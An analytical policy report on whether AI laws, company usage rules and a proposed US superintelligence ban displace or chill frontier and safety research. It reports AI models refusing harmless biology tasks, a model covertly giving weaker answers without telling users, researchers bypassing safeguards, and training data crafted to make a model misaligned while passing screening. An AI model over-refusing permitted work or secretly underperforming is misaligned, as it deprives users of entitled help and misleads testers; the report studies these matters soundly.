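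Even without a range for m, the risk formula gives its maximum for each leakage share. Leaving aside any lost safety research, if a tenth of the work moved abroad, foreign projects could be up to ten times as risky before a restriction raised total risk, but only 1.25 times as risky if 80% moved. Chip-heavy training is probably closer to the first case and research on algorithms may be closer to the second, so restricting only chip-heavy training could be justified even if the difference in care between domestic and foreign projects were the same for both.

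## AI laws in force in Italy, the European Union and US states

A shortage of chips limits how much frontier AI research could move abroad. The laws that already bind developers provide some evidence about whether they would want to move it. Companies have withheld products from the European Union because of its rules, but they can do that without moving any research, and these laws give them little reason to move research.

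### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the system. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a release (a finished version of a program). The effect disappeared by the third working day. Users with no listed organisation showed no effect, and broader measures of output did not change significantly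 in either group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in their 2024 follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the control group and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to do productive work on a given day, but only for two working days. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code. The only clear overall loss was that Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or other task) on a given day.

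Some Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. Searches don't show how many people got around the ban, and many employers prohibit these tools.

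The study measures the use of AI, not research to develop it. OpenAI had not built ChatGPT in Italy, so it had no research there to move. The productivity results are also out of date, since programmers now rely on far more capable systems. The evidence that people can easily reach a model running in another country still applies. A developer's closest equivalent to using a VPN is renting chips in a foreign data centre, as Chinese companies have done, but that costs far more and is easier for governments to notice.

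### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, since 2 August 2025. Under European Commission guidance, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

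The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The closest thing to a limit on development is in a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

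These duties depend on where a company sells its model, not where it does the research. The text of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A French developer that moved its laboratory to Texas would still have all these duties if it sold the model in France.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement were delayed by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices by 12 months to August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, notes that nothing already in force was rolled back, including the duties for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI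 Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The delay is therefore poor evidence that frontier developers had been leaving the EU.

The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Even this ban applies only to supplying and using such systems, so developers may still work on the underlying ability to generate images. The regulation also does not stop testers from producing abuse material to check whether a system complies, if national law gives them a defence.

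### The exemption for scientific research

The Act exempts models that developers build and use for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate exemption covers research, testing and development on any model before its release, except tests in real-world conditions. The Act therefore mostly doesn't apply to ordinary laboratory work on a future product.

How the EU AI Act applies is less clear when a company keeps a model for internal use, for example to automate its own AI research. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least when that use is essential to a product for EU customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, regards the wider question as open but thinks the scientific exemption is narrow. A general-purpose model that a company also sells has more than one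 purpose, so it would not qualify.

Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, also points out that the Act distinguishes scientific research from product development without defining either. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and counts work as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a company that ran thousands of AI agents to build its next model would be developing a product. The analogy is reasonable, but a court would not have to accept it.

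If the Act does cover internal models, it could give developers a reason to keep automated AI research out of Europe, though a much weaker one than a ban would. One of the definitions Pistillo relies on covers AI systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". A developer might avoid that provision by running its internal models in California, although another provision covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

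The exemption could also discourage academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that a researcher who puts a demo of a model on a website may have created an AI system that the Act regulates, because adding a user interface turns a model into a system. A cautious university might plausibly tell its researchers not to publish such demos, but this is not evidence that research has been lost.

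### Products withheld from Europe

Many AI products have reached the EU late or not at all. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after they reached the United States. Google's AI-written search summaries arrived nine months late, in only eight member states.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026.

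| Compared with the United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | None |

The 71-day wait was for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The developer interface was available in Europe from the same day as in the US, so European researchers could still study the model.

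GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and UK mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. The rate was higher in the EU than in the UK, which has similar data protection law but not the AI Act. GovAI thinks the difference is probably due to the EU's more aggressive enforcement of data protection rules and slower guidance on what they require, so comparing the two may not isolate the AI Act's effect.

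It is too early to conclude that the AI Act has no effect on releases. Its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission treats later versions from the same large training run as the same model. Some releases that the study counts as new may therefore not have had to comply yet. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

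The reasons for the delays are also disputed. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believe American companies are delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI had to rely on public sources, in which companies can give whatever reason suits them. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that regulators had by then clarified how data protection law applies, and that the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance. If clearer rules did reduce the delays, that fits real legal uncertainty better than a protest.

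News reports have sometimes overstated these results. Markeviciute (2026) wrote in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the rules were stalling AI adoption, but GovAI measured when models were released, not how many people or companies used them. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a trade group's survey, which found that nearly 60% of small European technology companies and 44% of small American ones had experienced product delays because of regulation. The survey asked about delays, not whether companies had relocated.

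A company's decision to withhold a product from a market is weak evidence that it has moved its own research abroad. Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and researchers there helped to build the first Llama model. A decade later, Meta could keep Llama 4 off the European market without closing the laboratory. Europeans lost a product, and outside researchers in Europe may have lost a model to test.

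### California, New York and Illinois

US states have passed laws aimed more directly at frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newer laws in those two states.

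| Law | Takes effect | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
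| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for companies of this size. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US states still disagree on key definitions and on which developers and models to cover.

California's threshold already looks outdated. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it, though the company would still have duties if any of its models exceeded it. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower.

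SB 53 also covers some activity before release. Pistillo notes that large developers must assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe from their internal use of frontier models. This provision comes closer to regulating research than any other in the state laws, since companies use their best models to develop new ones, but it doesn't prohibit that research.

### Warnings that developers would leave

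In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI still sells its models in the EU.

In August 2024 Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that a California bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, so the prediction was never tested. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, is much less strict, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since it took effect.

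A headquarters address is a crude measure, because a company can open its next laboratory in another state without moving its head office. A proper test would track where developers hire researchers and train models for several years before and after each law. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

Even a longer record of companies not relocating would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a research ban. A company that leaves California or the EU but keeps its customers there still has most of the same duties, so it pays for the move and gains almost nothing. Under a national ban on frontier research, like those some US politicians proposed in 2026, moving abroad could save the company's main business, unless the ban also covered its work abroad or kept its products out of the home market.

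Companies can also respond to the present laws in easier ways than moving research abroad, such as publishing a document or delaying a product. Neither would let them continue research that a ban prohibited. The present laws appear to have stopped almost no research, so there is very little evidence from which to estimate a leakage share.

GovAI reports that US export controls recently led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and a restricted version of its Mythos model. It suggests that American national security policy may now limit European access to frontier models more than Europe's own regulation does.

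## AI companies' rules and the outside researchers who test their models

The AI laws now in force stop almost no research, but researchers outside the AI companies must also follow the companies' own rules. Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' systems, so anyone who wants to test one needs an account. The developer can close that account, and its software can refuse requests automatically. Companies adopted these rules to prevent misuse, and the rules provide the most direct evidence on whether limits on dangerous uses of AI discourage safety research.

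### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Safety researchers often test a model by red teaming, which means trying to make it produce something it shouldn't, such as instructions for a weapon. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke the terms, without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and could also sue.

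Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and a smaller developer, Inflection, had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly and without warning suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures.

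Longpre and colleagues base their evidence of a chilling effect on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. Many researchers started a type of test only after seeing what happened to the first people who tried it. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, and researchers had an incentive to study milder problems that were less likely to annoy a company. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were too afraid to start, which could make the effect look smaller than it was. On the other hand, they had run into these problems themselves and were campaigning to change the rules. The conversations show that the effect existed but not how large it was.

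Some of this loss came directly from what the terms prohibited. The chilling effect came from uncertainty, because companies said they welcomed independent research but did not say which tests they would allow. OpenAI often enforced its terms loosely, but many researchers still hesitated to red-team its models.

### The safe-harbour proposal and what companies adopted

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed set rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and usually keeping it confidential for 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, or at least give them a fair appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified, so companies couldn't favour friendly researchers.

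OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, but it remained unclear exactly which tests this covered. Anthropic has relied partly on bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Anthropic (2025) announced a programme open only to invited participants, so that the company could respond quickly to each report. Participants in its model safety bounty may not publish a flaw without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Such a bounty can make a model safer, but it doesn't replace independent testing, because the company chooses the testers and decides which flaws they may publish.

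### Refusals of harmless biology

Automatic refusals probably now affect far more researchers than suspensions do. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous pathogen, or one from a select agent or a similarly hazardous source. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists, 144 of them harmless. The table compares refusals of the harmless requests in both studies.

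| Model | Protein-design tasks refused | Biology questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 2–5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | about 2% or less |

A model that answers nearly every harmless question may still refuse to help design a protein, which is closer to what a working scientist needs. But the 92% refusal rate that Weidener and colleagues report for Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, is hard to believe, because Kimi answered more than 70% of the dangerous questions in Marshall and colleagues' test. Weidener and colleagues' result may come from how they accessed the model or scored its answers.

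Stricter filters were not always better at distinguishing harmless work from dangerous work. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused every design task in the riskiest version, but Opus 4.7 also refused 77% of the harmless tasks, up from about a third for the two earlier models. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the riskiest tasks and only 3% of the harmless ones. Google seems to have made Gemini 3.1 Pro better at telling the two apart. It refused 46% of the dangerous questions in Marshall and colleagues' first test and 74% in July, with almost no change on harmless ones. Neither benchmark measured how well the filters resist deliberate attempts to get past them, so Opus 4.7's extra refusals may have had a benefit that these tests missed.

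The refusals most affect work on or near dangerous subjects, which includes a lot of safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7's wrongful refusals were mainly of safe questions about sensitive subjects. Another 149 of the benchmark's questions concern research that could be used for good or harm. Marshall and colleagues think models should discuss these questions with verified scientists but refuse to answer them for ordinary users. If an unverified virologist asks one for a legitimate project and the model refuses, the benchmark counts the refusal as a success.

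A refusal does more damage when an AI agent is carrying out a long series of steps, because it can stop the whole project. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces a test of such agents, in which refusal rates for legitimate tasks ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and software. It also quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who wrote in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration." These studies count refusals but don't measure how many projects were abandoned as a result, and a scientist who gets no answer may find one elsewhere.

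### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a filter detects a restricted request, the system normally passes it to a less capable Claude model, so the researcher still gets some help. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative to blocking so much was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August the company reduced the number of requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing more health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted.

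Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still advises against using Fable, including version 5.2, for professional biology. To discourage coordinated attacks on its filters, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before answering, including biology requests, but this also makes honest testing more expensive. Fable models also block attempts to extract their reasoning, and safety researchers often want to study that reasoning.

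AI researchers objected most to a different limit. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, at launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, but only a small group of people make such requests, so the limit could still affect many of them. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called the policy "anti-science" and "anti-safety", and some safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also objected.

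A hidden limit is worse for outside testers than an open refusal. A tester measuring how well Fable could automate AI research might have recorded a low score and concluded that the model was less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. Anthropic apologised within about a day of the release and said it would make the limit visible. The limit now covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and the systems that train large models, and much safety research doesn't involve these tasks.

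### Who can get trusted access

Wybitul (2025) proposed in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that only verified users should receive answers that could be used to help or harm. The same question can be innocent from one person and dangerous from another, so a filter that checks only the question will refuse some legitimate users and answer some dangerous ones. Companies have since set up programmes based on this principle.

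For computer security, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. According to a summary by daily.dev, individuals verify their identity and companies can request access for whole teams, but access for advanced research is by invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October. In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out conditions for organisations.

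| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic security, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Identity check and a description of the work |
| Anthropic security, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, background checks |
| Anthropic security, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Permission to test critical systems, review with the US government |
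| OpenAI security | Individuals and companies, by invitation for advanced research | Identity check |
| OpenAI biology | Organisations | Research that fits the institution's mission, controls against misuse by insiders |

Independent researchers are the main group left out. Under Anthropic's rules they can analyse malware and confirm that a flaw is real, but only organisations can get access for penetration testing (authorised break-ins) or for writing code that exploits a flaw. A small testing firm without an official accreditation must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. OpenAI's biology programme excludes scientists without an institution. It also requires institutions to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over a use that broke the terms, which a small university might refuse or accept only reluctantly. Both companies can withdraw access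 at their "sole discretion", although Anthropic limits this to activity that violates its policies.

Belonging to an institution isn't always enough to get access. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. A complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, says that academics outside the major research centres, including in Brazil, get blanket refusals. This is one person's account, but the program's entry rules make it plausible.

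Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals a version of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. In late August, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme for its Mythos-class models, which it was developing with the US government. It was still limiting other biologists and chemists to Opus-class models.

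Access can be quick for people who fit the rules. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's filters in the morning and approved by the company within three hours. It suggests that Anthropic was mainly approving people with published work and a link to an organisation. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer.

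These programmes help people who use AI to study viruses or defend computers. They do much less for people who want to test whether the safeguards work and publish the results, which is what the 2024 proposal was meant to support.

### The companies' case

The companies argue that a mistake in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. There is little independent evidence on models this strong. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' overall performance in virus-related laboratory work. However, the trial was too small to rule out a benefit, and today's models are far more capable.

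AI companies can't give an exception to everyone who claims to be a scientist, because some people lie about what they are doing. Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 after noticing activity that resembled bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites The New York Times. The users had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant any harm, so the case doesn't show that it prevented an attack.

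Exceptions can go wrong even with honest testers. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside organisations had tested its models' hacking abilities in set-ups that failed to keep the models' activity within the intended limits. Safeguards are sometimes lowered for such tests to find out what a model can do without them.

Longpre and colleagues responded to the risk of abuse by saying that a safe harbour would protect only people who could later show they had followed the rules. That works well for research on plagiarism or offensive text, but it is less reassuring when the model's answer is itself dangerous, because someone who has obtained a method for making a pathogen still has it after being punished. For those few subjects, it is better to check people in advance, ideally through someone other than the company whose model they want to test.

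Outside testing also has clear benefits. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, and Anthropic says it has since trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. But according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the discovery prompted the US restrictions that made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if they expect similar restrictions to follow.

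### How much safety work was lost

Nobody has measured how much safety research these rules have prevented. A study could check whether outside tests of OpenAI's models increased after it widened its safe harbour, compared with tests of models from companies that kept their rules the same. Without such a study, the best evidence against a general collapse in safety research is the work published despite the rules. Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 outside studies that found flaws in released models while the terms prohibited much of this testing. The lost research was probably concentrated in the most sensitive subjects and among people without contacts at the companies.

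Some researchers turned to models they could run themselves. In 2024, most outside testing was on models from OpenAI and Meta's Llama models. Longpre and colleagues attribute Llama's popularity to its downloadable weights, which let researchers test it on their own computers without risking their accounts. But researchers also choose open-weight models because they can examine the inner workings, which companies rarely allow with closed models, so the terms of service explain only part of the preference. There is no count of how many researchers switched because of the terms.

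In at least one recent case in biology, chatbots' refusals moved useful work to a Chinese model instead of stopping it. A researcher in Nigeria who was designing a Lassa fever vaccine reported that ChatGPT and Claude had restricted their help, and that DeepSeek had then helped complete the design.

Researchers lose more by switching models when the model itself is what they are studying. A flaw in Llama may not exist in Claude, which has different training and extra filters, so a study of Llama can't show whether Claude is safe. Someone seeking a weapon, however, can use any model that has the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that Marshall and colleagues thought models should refuse to answer for ordinary users. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, and open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones. Strict refusals by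 the leading companies may therefore still keep the most useful help from people who would misuse it.

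## The 2026 proposals to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

Current AI laws and company rules leave frontier research itself legal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would make much of it a crime. The bill is unlikely to pass before it lapses in early January 2027. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. But Casar wants to revive part of it in the next Congress, and its wording is a good test of whether a ban on dangerous AI research can spare safety research.

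### What the Act would forbid

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

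A second ban reaches much further. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six listed traits. Using the system only inside a company would count as deploying it. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of the traits:

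- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

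Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases, while the harshest penalties in the 2026 gain-of-function policy are the loss of federal funding and up to five years without new grants. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so researchers could commit a crime without meaning to build anything illegal.

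The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary also includes export controls. But American courts normally presume that a law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. An American company that trained a banned model in Malaysia might therefore escape the ban if the final law did not expressly cover work abroad. It could not bring the model back to the United States, because possessing it there would be a crime. The ban on possession gives companies less reason to move than a ban on development alone would, though they could still sell to customers in other countries.

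Sanders had already proposed a way to limit what research foreign laboratories could take over. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safety legislation, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards.

### Would it criminalise existing AI?

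Reason mainly objects that the Act would outlaw AI that companies already use. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who said in the press release announcing the bill that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. If the sponsors are right about the models, the companies that run them would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect, and so would anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these abilities.

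The sponsors could reply that no current system automates all of AI research, because people still choose the goals and check the results. That reading is possible, but a system that "greatly" accelerates the research would also be illegal. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason accepts that people could disagree about whether a doubling is "great".

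Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A program that only reads X-rays probably has none of the listed traits. The bill is more likely to affect a medical researcher who uses a general model, because general models are the most likely to be able to deceive people or write code for AI experiments.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the wording. It is weaker against people who believe today's models are already too dangerous, since they may want those models taken out of use. But a legislator who wants to stop only the next generation would need a definition that excludes today's models.

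### The narrower ban on self-improvement

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. For details, he referred the interviewer to the bill he and Sanders had already introduced, but that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

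Self-improving AI is hard to define because AI can do anywhere from a little to all of the work of building its successor. A ban on every AI system that contributes to AI research would cover ordinary coding assistants. If the ban covered only systems that improve themselves without human involvement, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step. Congress could limit the share of research that AI does, but it would need a way to measure that share inside companies whose work outsiders can't see.

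### What would happen to safety research

Because the precursor ban applies to systems rather than experiments, a researcher's good intentions would make no difference unless the final law exempted safety research. The pause depends on how much computing power was used to train a system, so it would affect different work. The table applies both rules to four kinds of safety research, assuming no exemption.

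| Safety research | Precursor ban | Pause above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Unclear, but illegal to keep a model that displays one | Probably legal on existing models |
| Training small misaligned models | Illegal if the model deceives people, otherwise unclear | Legal |
| Interpretability | Legal on models without a listed trait | Probably legal |
| Using AI to automate safety research | Illegal with most systems capable of it | Probably legal with existing models |

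A court could treat extra training of an existing model as work on an advanced system, but the pause would still do much less harm to safety research than the precursor ban.

**Testing for dangerous abilities.** A company often can't know whether a model can hack into computers until someone tests it. If the test shows that it can, the company possesses an illegal system and has written proof that the company knows this. An outside tester who uses the model through an account probably does not possess it, but the company would have to delete the model before anyone could repeat the test.

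A company could not safely avoid this by refusing to test, because ignoring an obvious risk may be reckless. But it would still have a reason to avoid the most thorough tests, in which researchers train a model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. That training could itself create an illegal system. Veterinary laboratories had a milder version of this problem under the select agent rules, and some stopped testing for listed pathogens.

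Researchers sometimes train a small model to behave badly so they can study the cause and test remedies. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write training data that passed safety screening but made a small research model misaligned. The pause would not affect a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The precursor ban depends on a model's traits, so it could outlaw a tiny model that had learned to deceive people but might allow one that had only learned to give bad advice. US gain-of-function rules cause a similar problem when they cover experiments on a bacterium that rarely makes people ill.

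The researchers could argue that deception in such a small model could never lead to superintelligence, but a court might reject this argument because deception is explicitly listed. They would also need a legal replacement for Claude, because a model that can design misaligned training data and improve it over many attempts may well be able to accelerate other AI research too.

**Interpretability** research examines the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour. None of the known traits would make the analysis itself illegal, but researchers usually need the model's weights. They could continue to study older and weaker models. But if a strong open-weight model could hack into computers, an American who downloaded it for study would be committing a crime, while a scientist in Toronto could still study it. The ban would then push safety work abroad, and the United States would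 lose research on the models that most need it.

**Using AI to automate safety research** is the clearest conflict, because the first trait on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. An AI agent that can design an experiment on honesty, write the code and interpret the results can usually do the same for an experiment on making models more capable. Narrower tools, such as a program that searches another model's output for signs of cheating, would probably remain legal.

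The results of safety research also overlap with those of capability research. A set of hacking exercises with automatic scoring can show how dangerous a model is, but a developer can also use it to train a model to hack better. If interpretability researchers discover why a model makes a certain kind of mistake, its developer can correct the mistake and sell a more capable product.

Restricting what a system can do will therefore restrict a lot of safety research too. A rule based on how people use the system could permit that research, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, and a company could describe much of its capability research as safety work. The same choice would arise for Casar's narrower bill.

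Some safety researchers still support the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, endorsed the bill and said that with superintelligence "we shouldn't be playing such games". A ban that prevents a catastrophe can be worthwhile even if it also ends a great deal of useful research, because D·r in the net gain formula could be much larger than S.

### Would a US ban hand the lead to China?

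President Trump describes AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in the week Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* argues that a ban would push research underground or to less trustworthy states.

The warning about less trustworthy states is about displacement. But China could take the lead without any extra research if it continued its existing work while American companies stopped. The leakage share would then be zero, and total research risk would fall. The remaining worry, which the risk formula leaves out, is that the country with the strongest AI might be able to dominate the others.

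How soon China could take the lead depends on how well its developers would do without American models to follow. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that the best Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones. If American progress stopped and Chinese progress continued at its current pace, the gap would close in three to six months. If Chinese developers progressed only half as quickly because they had fewer new results to copy, closing it would take six months to a year. The halved pace is an illustrative assumption, and China's shortage of chips could lengthen the delay.

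The pause would probably outlast this gap. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but those agencies already had staff. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire scarce specialists and write rules for a new field before the pause could end. Because followers depend on the leader, there is good reason to think a US ban would slow China down, but not that China would stay behind for good.

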